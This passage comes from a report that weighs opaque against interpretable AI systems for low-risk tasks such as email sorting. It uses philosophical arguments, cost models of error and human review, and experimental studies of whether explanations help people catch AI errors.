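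The argument depends on how much a correct answer helps compared with how much an error harms, so it is not enough for errors to be minor. Filing a newsletter correctly, for example, may save its reader two seconds. If correct answers help that little, even rare mistakes can outweigh the benefit.

The argument also assumes that people can work out the possible harm in advance. A biased system may do hidden harm, and a brittle one may have blind spots that lead to very bad decisions. One law firm's email system apparently deleted a court order, for example, even though most messages that a spam filter deletes are worthless. The best reply is to limit what the system can do. At worst, a program that outlines objects in an image will draw a bad outline, and an email sorter that can move messages but not delete them will misplace one. Misplacing a court order is still serious if nobody looks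 for it, but the firm can at least get it back.

Even with that limit, the argument mostly shows that an opaque system is better than doing the work by hand. The list of forty rules would also save the clerks time, so the argument favors the network over the rules only if the network's extra accuracy is worth more than the rules' readability.

### The argument from medicine

Doctors have long used treatments that they could not explain. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, credits the philosopher Alex John London with first defending opaque medical AI on the strength of its tested results, in 2019. London's argument has roughly these steps:

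1. Doctors are right to use a treatment that tests have shown to work, even if nobody knows how it works.
2. Tests can show in the same way that an AI system is accurate, even if nobody can follow it.
3. A less accurate system harms patients, because it misses diseases and sends people for unnecessary tests.
4. So medicine should not give up accuracy for interpretability without good evidence that patients gain something in return.

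London's examples include aspirin, which doctors prescribed as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and lithium, which they have used to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" and warns that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

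Grote objects that the results of AI trials don't generalize as well as those of drug trials. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, doctors can often expect a similar effect elsewhere. An AI system may fail in another hospital in the same city, because the staff use different cameras or label their data differently. He cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade.

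The natural reply is to test the system where people will use it and to keep testing it. London makes a similar recommendation, that hospitals should use a system only for tasks on which it has been tested and should keep checking its accuracy as conditions change. A company that sorts mail can do this far more easily than a hospital, because it has last year's mail, knows where each message belonged, and hurts nobody if a test fails. But few companies would run anything like a clinical trial on a mail sorter, and the comparison with aspirin works only for systems that somebody has tested.

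Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a less accurate but interpretable system could lead to better care than a more accurate, opaque one. A diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it, and doctors may make better use of a system they understand. If they distrust an opaque system, they may refuse to use it or ignore its advice, so its extra accuracy is wasted. Research on "algorithm aversion" has found that people often reject good advice from a program after seeing it make a mistake, and that they do so more when the program seems opaque.

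Experiments suggest that an accurate AI system does not always improve people's decisions. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes one in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with help from an AI system that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. This is a low-stakes task, so the gap between a system's accuracy and its users' results is not limited to hospitals. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those who had help from a system with 85% accuracy did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

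However, these experiments show that accuracy is not enough without showing that interpretability would help. Buijsman reports that common kinds of post hoc explanation have made little or no difference to people's performance, though explanations designed to make an answer easy to check have done better in a few studies. He also concedes that the objection from results doesn't apply to an opaque system that leads to better results in practice.

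The objection that people may ignore good advice from an opaque system does not apply to many low-risk systems. A message sorter, for example, moves each message to a folder without anyone deciding whether to accept its choice. The objection matters more for a tool that suggests replies, because a clerk decides whether to use them.

### Justified belief without understanding

Behind London's argument is a general idea about knowledge. Philosophers call it reliabilism, and Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, adapted it to computer simulations, which often involve far too many steps for a person to check. Their "computational reliabilism" makes the following argument:

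1. If a belief comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, the belief is justified.
2. A computer system can be such a process even if nobody can follow all its steps.
3. So a person can be justified in believing its output without following how the system reached it.

One argument for choosing a reliable but opaque system uses an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. The owner can benefit from the machine's reliability without understanding how it works.

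Durán and Formanek require reasons for thinking that a machine is reliable, whereas traditional reliabilism doesn't require its owner to know that it is. They name four sources of such reasons. Developers can verify that the program correctly carries out the intended calculation and validate its results against the world. They can check whether differently built models agree (robustness analysis). They can also look at the record of past successes and failures, and draw on expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own because experts have their quirks. Each source needs its own justification, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends.

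Buijsman illustrates what expert knowledge can add with a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The system might score well on a test. But experts have no reason to think that the shape of a face indicates criminality, so the system would not count as reliable under this theory.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the theory to medical AI and adds an argument against relying on explanations. If a second program produces a chart of what the first is doing, a doctor still needs a reason to believe the chart, since the second program may be just as opaque as the first. This is a strong argument against post hoc explanations, but it is much weaker against the forty rules, because the clerk reads the rules that actually sort the mail.

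Durán and Jongsma distinguish believing an output from acting on it. A reliable system can justify a doctor in believing a diagnosis, but she still has to decide what would be good for the patient. Similarly, a clerk in the mailroom may be justified in believing that a message is junk, because the network is nearly always right, but still be wrong to delete it, because keeping it does no harm.

Grote considers computational reliabilism a promising research programme but still too vague. It formally defines a reliable system as one whose next result is more likely to be trustworthy than that of an unreliable process that was right the first time by luck. He argues that this standard is too low, because a system could meet it by being slightly better than a very poor predecessor. The theory doesn't specify how accurate a hospital's system must be, or how to run the checks. A company with a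 low-risk task has the same problem, but its mistakes do less harm, so it can set its own standard by trial and error.

### Reliable on which cases?

The most difficult objection to reliabilism concerns which cases to count. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, point out that reliabilists must specify "the process" before anyone can ask how reliable it is. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* illustrates this with a person who believes that she is looking at a computer. The process behind her belief can be described as eyesight, eyesight in good conditions, or eyesight at that place and time, and each description may give a different reliability.

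The mail sorter has the same problem. Suppose it files 9,800 of 10,000 messages correctly, but 100 of the 10,000 are legal notices and it files only 60 of those correctly. It is then 98% accurate overall, 98.4% accurate on everything except legal notices, and 60% accurate on legal notices. If it files a court's message as junk, the clerk has to decide which of these figures to go by.

Measuring reliability over the broadest class, every possible input, isn't useful because almost no AI system would count as reliable. In one test, an image recogniser that identified vehicles perfectly from ordinary angles misclassified 97% of their possible poses and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. The narrowest class, this one message, isn't useful either, because the system is then either 100% or 0% reliable and nobody knows which. A sensible compromise is to count inputs similar to the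 one at hand, but people can disagree about which inputs are similar.

Roth and Tolbert argue that making predictions about many individuals at once eases the related problem of estimating the probability of a single event. High-volume, low-risk systems seem well placed to benefit. A company that sorts thousands of messages a day can measure accuracy separately for each supplier, language and subject, and soon has enough cases in most of these groups. This helps least with rare messages, which may be the ones that matter most. A firm that receives two court orders a year will wait a long time for a useful accuracy figure.

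### From the hospital to the spam filter

One argument for opaque AI in low-risk settings is that if it is acceptable in medicine, where mistakes can kill, it is also acceptable in a spam filter. This relies on the unstated assumption that whatever is acceptable when the stakes are high is also acceptable when they are low.

That premise is false. People accept the side effects of chemotherapy because cancer is so dangerous, but it would be foolish to accept them from a cold remedy. Similarly, London tolerates opacity because inaccuracy can kill people, so his reason weakens as errors become less harmful. Four percentage points of extra accuracy could spare a hospital 40 wrong diagnoses per thousand patients, but they save the mailroom only 20 minutes per thousand messages.

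Opacity also usually does less harm when the stakes are low. Hatherley and colleagues list worries that an opaque medical system may hide biases that endanger patients, or leave it unclear who is responsible when a patient is harmed. Grote adds that it can keep patients from taking part in decisions about their own treatment. Most of these worries have no serious counterpart when software files a newsletter. But reliability also matters less when the stakes are low, so low stakes alone can't settle whether its benefits outweigh the harm of opacity.

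The better choice can easily differ between two low-risk systems. The owner of a photo collection gains almost nothing from knowing why a tagger chose "beach", so even a slight improvement in accuracy is a good reason to pick an opaque tagger. A company whose suppliers keep changing their invoices may want rules that a clerk can correct in a minute, and that could be worth more than 20 minutes per thousand messages.

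Part of the medical argument also applies in low-risk settings. If good test results can justify relying on a drug or a diagnostic system that nobody understands, they can justify relying on an opaque mail sorter too, because the argument depends on evidence rather than stakes. This is a reason to reject the claim that nobody should ever rely on a system they can't understand. It doesn't show that the company should prefer an opaque system, which depends on whether the errors it would prevent matter more than the help a readable system would give.

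## How do error costs and review costs settle the choice?

A company can weigh the errors an opaque system prevents against the help a readable one gives by pricing both. The small model below does this for the mailroom. Its numbers are invented, so only the reasoning applies to real systems.

### A price for each decision

Let e be a system's error rate, c the error cost, h the cost of one human review and d the detection rate. If nobody reviews the output, the expected cost per decision is

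e × c

If somebody reviews every output, the company pays for the review and for the errors that the reviewer misses:

h + e × (1 − d) × c

The neural network still misfiles 2% of messages. The readable sorter misfiles 4%, which is better than the forty rules. A clerk paid $24 an hour spends half a minute on each review, so a review costs $0.20. She catches 80% of the readable sorter's errors, because she can see what decided each case, but only 30% of the network's.

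| Error cost | Opaque, no review | Opaque, reviewed | Interpretable, no review | Interpretable, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | **$0.02** | $0.214 | $0.04 | $0.208 |
| $10 | **$0.20** | $0.34 | $0.40 | $0.28 |
| $25 | $0.50 | $0.55 | $1.00 | **$0.40** |
| $100 | $2.00 | $1.60 | $4.00 | **$1.00** |

When an error costs $1, the cheapest option is the network without review. At $100, it is the readable sorter with review, which costs $1.00 per message, compared with $1.60 for the reviewed network. If an error costs c dollars, the unreviewed network costs 0.02c per message and the reviewed sorter costs 0.20 + 0.008c. The two are equal at c = 0.20/0.012, or about $16.67, and above that the reviewed sorter is cheaper.

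Without review, the network is the better choice at any stakes, because its error rate is 2% and the readable sorter's is 4%. The stakes affect the choice only because they determine whether review is worth its cost. Reviewing 100 messages from the readable sorter prevents 3.2 errors, which is worthwhile if an error costs more than $6.25. Reviewing 100 from the network prevents only 0.6, which is worthwhile if an error costs more than $33.33. Low stakes therefore favour the opaque network, because review then costs more than the errors it prevents, and interpretability in this model is useful only for improving review.

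The company only needs to know whether its error cost is above or below $16.67. An ordinary misfiled message wastes half a minute, or $0.20, which is far below that break-even point. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends reporting such break-even prices for AI tools so that readers who know their own stakes can decide for themselves.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives nearly the same rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of an error by more than h/c, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. In the mailroom, an ordinary error costs no more than a review, so h/c is at least 1 and review isn't worthwhile even for a sorter that is always wrong. People may as well move misfiled messages when they come across them.

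### Changing the assumptions

The comparison depends most on the 80% detection rate. If the clerk catches 30% of the errors from either system, the readable sorter is never the better choice, because it makes twice as many errors and she misses the same share of them. For it to leave fewer errors than the network after review, she must catch a share d of its errors such that 4% × (1 − d) is less than 2% × 0.7, which means d must be above 65%.

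It would take experiments to find out whether real reviewers do that much better with a readable system. There is some reason to doubt it in the mailroom, since a clerk who reads a message can usually tell where it belongs without knowing how the sorter works.

Even if the clerk caught every error, the readable sorter would cost $0.20 per message, so the unreviewed network would still be cheaper whenever an error costs less than $10. With the original forty rules, which misfile 6% of messages, and the same 80% detection rate, this threshold rises to $25. If the readable sorter let her check a message in a quarter of the time, for $0.05, the threshold would fall to about $4.17.

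The model also leaves out correct answers that reviewers change to wrong ones, which Lonkar recommends counting separately. Suppose the clerk wrongly moves 1% of the messages that were in the right folder. For every 100 messages from the network, she then fixes 0.6 errors and creates 0.98, so reviewing its output makes things worse whatever an error costs. Reviewing the readable sorter still helps, but the switching point rises from $16.67 to about $83.

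The chance of catching an error isn't fixed either, because people who look longer find more. In Lijo's model, a worker finds an existing error within V minutes with probability 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. A found error takes R minutes to repair, and a missed one takes up c minutes later. If the worker checks for the ideal length of time, errors get through at the rate κ/(c − R) however often the system errs, unless it already errs less often than that, in which case checking isn't worthwhile.

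Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which gives a rate of about 0.85%. A system with 2% errors and one with 4% would therefore end up equally reliable, but the worker would spend three and a half minutes longer checking each output of the second. Interpretability would improve the final result only by making errors faster to find. If it halved κ, the rate would fall to 0.42%. But the example assumes that a missed error wastes ten hours, which is a lot. If it wastes one hour, the rate is 10%, which is above both systems' error rates, so neither is worth checking and the one with fewer errors is again the better choice.

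Both models add errors up one at a time, which understates the harm when many systems or messages fail together.

### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

A company can also review only some messages. In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains, usually leaving the case to a person. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses two thresholds for yes-or-no questions. The system accepts cases above the upper threshold, rejects cases below the lower one and sends those in between to people. In the paper's simulations, reviewing more cases brings diminishing returns, because the system was more likely to get the additional cases right anyway.

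Suppose the least confident 10% of messages contain 70% of each sorter's errors, and the clerk reviews only those. Per message, the network then costs

0.1 × 0.20 + 0.02 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.3) × c = 0.02 + 0.0158c

This beats no review once an error costs about $4.76, compared with $33.33 when she has to review everything. The same procedure costs 0.02 + 0.0176c with the readable sorter, so the network is now cheaper at any stakes. The clerk's higher detection rate helps only with the tenth of messages that she sees, while the readable sorter's extra errors also occur in the other nine tenths. The readable sorter with full review still becomes the cheapest of these options, but only above about $23. (Reviewing some share between a tenth and everything could bring that point down.)

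Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, tested selective review on a similar low-risk task, sorting 47,837 IT help desk requests into eight categories. The costs were again illustrative: 0 for a correct route, 1 for sending the request to a person and 5 for a wrong route. The systems tested included a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word or pair of words and is fairly readable, and DistilBERT, an opaque neural network.

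| System | Cost per request, no human triage | Cost per request, unsure cases to people |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.763 | 0.472 |
| DistilBERT | 0.615 | 0.396 |

The opaque system did better both times, as the mailroom model predicts, because Gupta assumes that people always route a request correctly, so readability can't improve their decisions. But the readable system with selective review did much better than the opaque one without it. For this help desk, deciding which requests to send to people mattered more than the choice of system. The logistic regression sent 29.5% of requests to people, and its wrong routes fell from 15.3% of all requests to 3.5%.

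Selective review depends on accurate confidence scores, which are part of reliability and don't require anyone to understand how the system works. Some systems don't produce them. Gupta also tried four small language models, mostly with poor results. In one setup, GPT-4o-mini reported 100% confidence on every request and was right on 46%. Adjusting the figure to match the model's real accuracy made it correct on average, but it was still the same for every request, so reviewers could not use it to choose which ones to check. The language models were given at most 24 examples, against more than 33,000 for the trained systems, so their low accuracy shows little about what language models can do.

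Two systems with nearly equal accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time; both models are opaque. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. These figures come from a high-stakes medical task, but a company buying a mail sorter has the same reason to ask how well the sorter's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

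Designers can sometimes add this information from outside the model. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested language models on financial documents and allowed at most 1% of all output items to be wrong after human review. When the models stated no confidence, people had to check every item. When the models had to cite the source text and state their confidence, people had to check only 49% of items, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 setups. Users in low-risk settings could accept more errors and check less. *Pinocchio* (2026) estimates language models' confidence without looking inside them. Of the 571 answers it rated reliable, 27 (4.7%) were wrong, which may be fine for sorting newsletters but not for trading shares.

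Confidence can also fail on unfamiliar data. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a system that predicts when a river will become too warm for salmon. On familiar data, a simple rule based on the system's confidence cost less than a more complex estimate of its error risk (0.416 against 0.567 per day). On ten other river stations, a check for unfamiliar conditions flagged every case, and the only safe policy left was to review them all.

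The reviewer's weaknesses matter too. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposes learning to defer, in which a system learns to pass a case to a person when the person is likely to do better, rather than whenever the system is unsure. In a hypothetical example, a model is bad at recognising a rare type of skin cancer but the doctor working with it is even worse, so the model should answer even when its confidence is low. Likewise, the network should not send Portuguese messages to a clerk who can't read Portuguese. If the person is equally good at everything, learning to defer reduces to the older method of applying a fixed penalty for each case passed on. Yu and colleagues add that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the system on the cases she receives. In their data, that required her to be correct about 93% of the time.

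If people see only some of the cases, the most accurate system overall may not be the best one to work with. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, assume that a right decision scores 1, a wrong one scores −β, and solving a case by hand subtracts λ. A person who is right with probability a should accept the system's answer when its confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β). With a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, this threshold is 75%. Below it, the person ignores the system, so its accuracy there doesn't affect the result, and a designer could give up some of that accuracy to do better above the threshold.

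The argument is sound, but the experiments give it only weak support. Training for teamwork raised the expected payoff in 10 of 12 comparisons, yet the payoff from the actual decisions fell in 9. The argument also matters less when mistakes do less harm, because the threshold falls, so people accept more answers and overall accuracy becomes a better guide.

### When some errors cost more than others

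Some errors do more harm than others, though this report has so far treated them all alike. A newsletter in the orders folder wastes a few seconds, while an order in the junk folder may lose a sale. The salmon study assigned a cost of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. With those costs and a reviewer who makes no mistakes, people should check a prediction of safe water if its chance of error is above 1/100, but a prediction of warm water only if its chance of error is above 1/3.

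The same calculation gives the mailroom a review policy. Suppose a message wrongly filed as junk costs $20 on average, any other misfiling costs $0.20, and a perfect reviewer costs $0.20 a message. The reviewer should check messages filed as junk whenever the chance of error is above 1%, and never check the other folders. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that the order of review should depend on whether a reviewer can fix the error, as well as on the error's likelihood and impact and the cost of checking.

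Designers can often lower the error cost, which may be easier than choosing a better sorter. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, tested an early spam filter under different assumptions about what happened to blocked messages. If the filter deleted them, losing one legitimate message counted as much as letting through 999 pieces of spam. If it returned them with a request to resend them to a private address, blocking a legitimate message counted as much as letting through 9. At 9, the best version of the filter cut the error cost to about a quarter of what it was with no filter. At 999, some versions had over four times the error cost of no filter, and the researchers concluded that the filter wasn't safe to use. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* also considers a filter that only flags suspected spam and leaves it visible in the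 owner's mailbox.

When no one reviews the output, the system that makes more errors can still be the better choice if its errors do less harm. In *Measure Before You Train*, Lucca (2026) compared systems for handling one person's inbox on 231 real emails. A simple classifier based on word weights was more accurate than Gemma 4, a language model, at identifying message types (79% against 74%). But it ignored 12 of the 68 emails that needed a reply or a task, while Gemma 4 ignored only 3. Gemma 4 erred in the other direction, creating useless tasks and leaving junk in the inbox.

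Lucca counts a useless task or a piece of leftover junk as 1 and an unneeded draft as 0.5. If a missed email costs p, the totals are

Simple classifier: 12p + 9.5

Gemma 4: 3p + 69.5

The simple classifier has the lower cost until p reaches about 6.7. The more readable system is therefore the better choice when stakes are low and the opaque one when they are high, which is the opposite of the mailroom model. The owner could narrow the gap by making the classifier ignore fewer messages, a change that cut its missed emails from 12 to 7. With only 231 emails, the cost differences among the leading systems were not statistically significant, so this is better evidence for the method than for either system.

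### What the model leaves out

Interpretability has benefits that don't depend on review. If they are worth b per message, the unreviewed readable sorter has a net cost of 0.04c − b per message, which is lower than the unreviewed network's when b is more than 0.02c. For ordinary misfilings, where c is $0.20, that threshold is $4 per thousand messages, or ten minutes of the clerk's time. When stakes are low, interpretability is less useful for review, but choosing a readable system for other reasons adds little cost.

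Debugging is probably the most valuable of these benefits in a mailroom. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes EluciDebug, a system that shows users how an email classifier reached its result and lets them point out words that it wrongly relies on or ignores. If such corrections brought the readable sorter's error rate below 2%, that sorter would be the better choice whatever the stakes. The company can also correct the network by retraining it on messages that people have moved, but that takes more examples, and nobody can be sure in advance what else will change.

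People may also learn from a readable system, but it may show them what predicts an outcome without showing what causes it. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine, gives an example in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). A model that predicted deaths in hospital relied partly on whether a priest had visited. The visit was a sign that a patient was dying, not a cause. Doctors who saw that the model used it might have lost trust in the model, even though it was accurate. Similarly, a manager might discover that complaints tend to arrive on Mondays without learning why customers complain.

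A third benefit is that people can contest a decision if they know the reason for it. In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, Leslie (2019) lists the loss of this ability among the harms of AI. But he also writes that a spam detector raises fewer ethical problems than a cancer detector and needs less oversight. Shah thinks the law should require explanations when software denies people jobs, loans or bail. A customer whose complaint is misfiled hardly needs an explanation, because a clerk can reread the message and move it.

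But the error cost in the model covers only the company's own losses. If the network files a job application as junk, the company may lose nothing, because it hires somebody else, while the applicant loses the chance of a job. A company following the formula will choose the unreviewed network unless it includes the applicant's loss in c.

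## Do people catch more errors when they can see how a system works?

In most experiments, people who could see how an AI system reached its answers caught no more of its errors than people who saw only the answers, and sometimes they caught fewer. Explanations helped mainly when they let people check an answer faster than they could work it out themselves.

This weakens the case for reviewing the readable mail sorter, which rested on the invented assumption that the clerk catches 80% of the sorter's errors but only 30% of the network's.

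### Seeing the formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that used either two or eight features of each apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the formula itself, including the dollar value it gave to each bathroom.

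People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what it would predict, but this didn't help them catch its mistakes. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices.

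The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd apartment. In the last experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual layout, and the gap almost disappeared. A designer can add that kind of warning to an opaque system too, because the warning describes the input, not the system's workings. For example, a mail sorter could flag the first message from a new sender even if no one knows how it sorts messages.

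### Explanations that persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Bansal and colleagues, used a task much closer to sorting mail. People decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with help from a system that was right 84% of the time. Everyone who had help saw the system's answer and its confidence. Some also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the answer. About 100 people took part in each version.

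Working alone, people were right about the beer reviews 82% of the time. That rose to 89% when they saw the system's answer and confidence score, and was 88% when they also saw the highlights. The explanations didn't raise overall accuracy because they helped people when the system was right and misled them when it was wrong, apparently because a reason makes any answer more convincing. The same happened with law school admission questions, where a person had written the explanations. With book reviews, however, highlights raised accuracy on the system's errors by 5%, perhaps because most of those errors were easy for people to spot.

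*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

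Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments, the AI system was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. At recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system, so they were good at judging when to overrule it. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers.

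The mailroom is probably more like the bird example, since the clerk can usually correct the sorter without an explanation. A gap as wide as 80% to 30% is therefore hard to believe.

These results apply fairly well to low-risk work such as checking photo tags, but poorly to hospital work such as diagnosis. Most participants in the studies described here were ordinary people doing short tasks for small payments, and nobody suffered if they made a mistake.

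### Language models that explain themselves

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked, and the reasons often sound good even when the answer is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions and a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

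| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The last column shows the detection rate. Explanations lowered it and links raised it. All the rates are low because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the differences between the rates are more informative than the rates themselves.

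Links helped even though people seldom used them. When an answer came with links, people opened one only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 people never opened any. Those who opened a link under a wrong answer gave the right answer 37% of the time, versus 24% for those who didn't, though more careful people may also be more likely to click. Explanations did help in one situation, when they contradicted themselves. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with an inconsistent explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one.

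Explanations can still improve overall results if the system is mostly right. If a model is right 90% of the time and people react as they did in this experiment, they would be right about 63% of the time with answers alone and 72% with explanations. But someone who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time. If explanations help only by making people agree more often, a company can get the same benefit more cheaply by dropping human review.

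Explanations do so little partly because people often barely read them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed 283 people's predictions of which university students would drop out. Each person made a prediction, saw the system's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final prediction. In 45% of cases they looked at the explanation for less than five seconds. The researchers had hidden an instruction in one explanation to test whether people were paying attention, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed it. However, the system had just agreed with their prediction, so they had little reason to read on.

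When the system disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Among people with no experience of AI, written explanations raised these figures to 77% and 73%. The explanations were very persuasive but hardly helped these people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Visible reasoning gives a reviewer more to examine. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and story was morally acceptable. Each of 800 people read one piece of reasoning and said whether it contained an error. They caught 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions, where an important step was missing. A confident tone made them catch fewer errors. Omissions were also the most common flaw in the models' unaltered reasoning,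 which fits the earlier evidence that visible reasoning often leaves out what decided the answer.

The researchers chose moral questions as a worst case because nobody can look up the answers, so people might catch more errors in the mailroom. But people also reported errors in 15.5% of the reasoning that had none, and false alarms are a serious problem when real errors are rare. If the reasoning behind 20 of 1,000 messages contained a contradiction, then at these rates the clerk would flag 14 of the 20, along with 152 messages whose reasoning was fine.

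### When explanations do help

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, got better results with mazes. In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. An AI system that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the system was wrong, the route went through a wall.

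The drawn route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which measured 50 squares by 50. There, people who saw the route only had to follow a line and look for walls, instead of choosing between a long search and trusting the system. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same route but worked no better than no explanation, because they took so much effort to follow.

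The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) draws on these experiments to recommend making AI-written code easy to check, and notes that people engage more when the stakes are higher. This is a problem for low-risk systems, where people have the least reason to check an answer. An explanation for a mail sorter therefore has to save more effort than one for a medical system before anyone will use it.

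Fok and Weld (2023) generalize this in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare the maze with a class of mathematical problems whose solutions may take a very long time to find but little time to check. An explanation is most useful when checking the answer with it takes much less time than doing the task alone.

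Two of their examples show that explanations of the same form can differ in whether they let a reader check the answer. In the first, a system says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted source, so the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. In the second, a system calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. A reader who stops there won't find out that the reviewer thought the film was terrible. A mail sorter that highlights the word "invoice" is more like the second system, because the message may be a complaint about an invoice.

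Fok and Weld classified 29 tests of explanations from earlier research. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three people did just as well with only the answer and a confidence score. The pattern is impressive, though Fok and Weld built their theory to account for these results and decided themselves which explanations allowed verification. The experiment by Kim and colleagues is a fairer test because it came later, and its results fit the theory. Links let people verify an answer and raised the detection rate, while explanations that only supported the answer lowered it.

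If this account is right, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help with a single decision. A route drawn after the fact is as useful as the one the system followed if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. But an explanation may be able to confirm an answer without being able to disprove one, since the exit could still be right even if the route hits a wall. Fok and Weld limit their argument to people deciding individual cases, and accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults and auditors check a system.

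Other studies suggest that the right kind of explanation, or more practice, might help. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 179 people four predictions about loan applications, two of them wrong. Of the three kinds of explanation tested, only counterfactuals significantly improved decisions, though people liked rules best. Counterfactuals describe what would have to change for the system to give a different answer. But the counterfactual group started from a lower score and ended level with the group that saw rules, at about 2.4 right out of 4, compared with the 2 expected from guessing.

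*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. Only 10 of the 74 papers included experiments in which people found out whether they had been right. When people received both explanations and this feedback, they and the AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though that estimate is uncertain, and when they received explanations without feedback, they underperformed it by 0.31. Perhaps people need to see whether answers were right before they can learn which explanations to distrust.

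That would help in low-risk tasks, where feedback often arrives quickly and a mistake made while learning does little harm. But no experiment in the collection varied the feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every review whether they had been right. The participants outperformed the system, but they did equally well without explanations.

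*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. A clerk hardly ever has to justify moving an email, so only the gain in accuracy matters for her. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible. In the mailroom, that would mean planting some errors and counting how many the clerk catches with and without the explanation.

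### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

People can check some outputs, such as the outline of a heart on a scan, without knowing how the system produced them. When reviewers check a sales forecast, they don't yet have the actual sales to compare it with, so they can judge only the reasoning, and sound reasoning can lead to a wrong forecast.

The table applies Fok and Weld's test to some common low-risk tasks.

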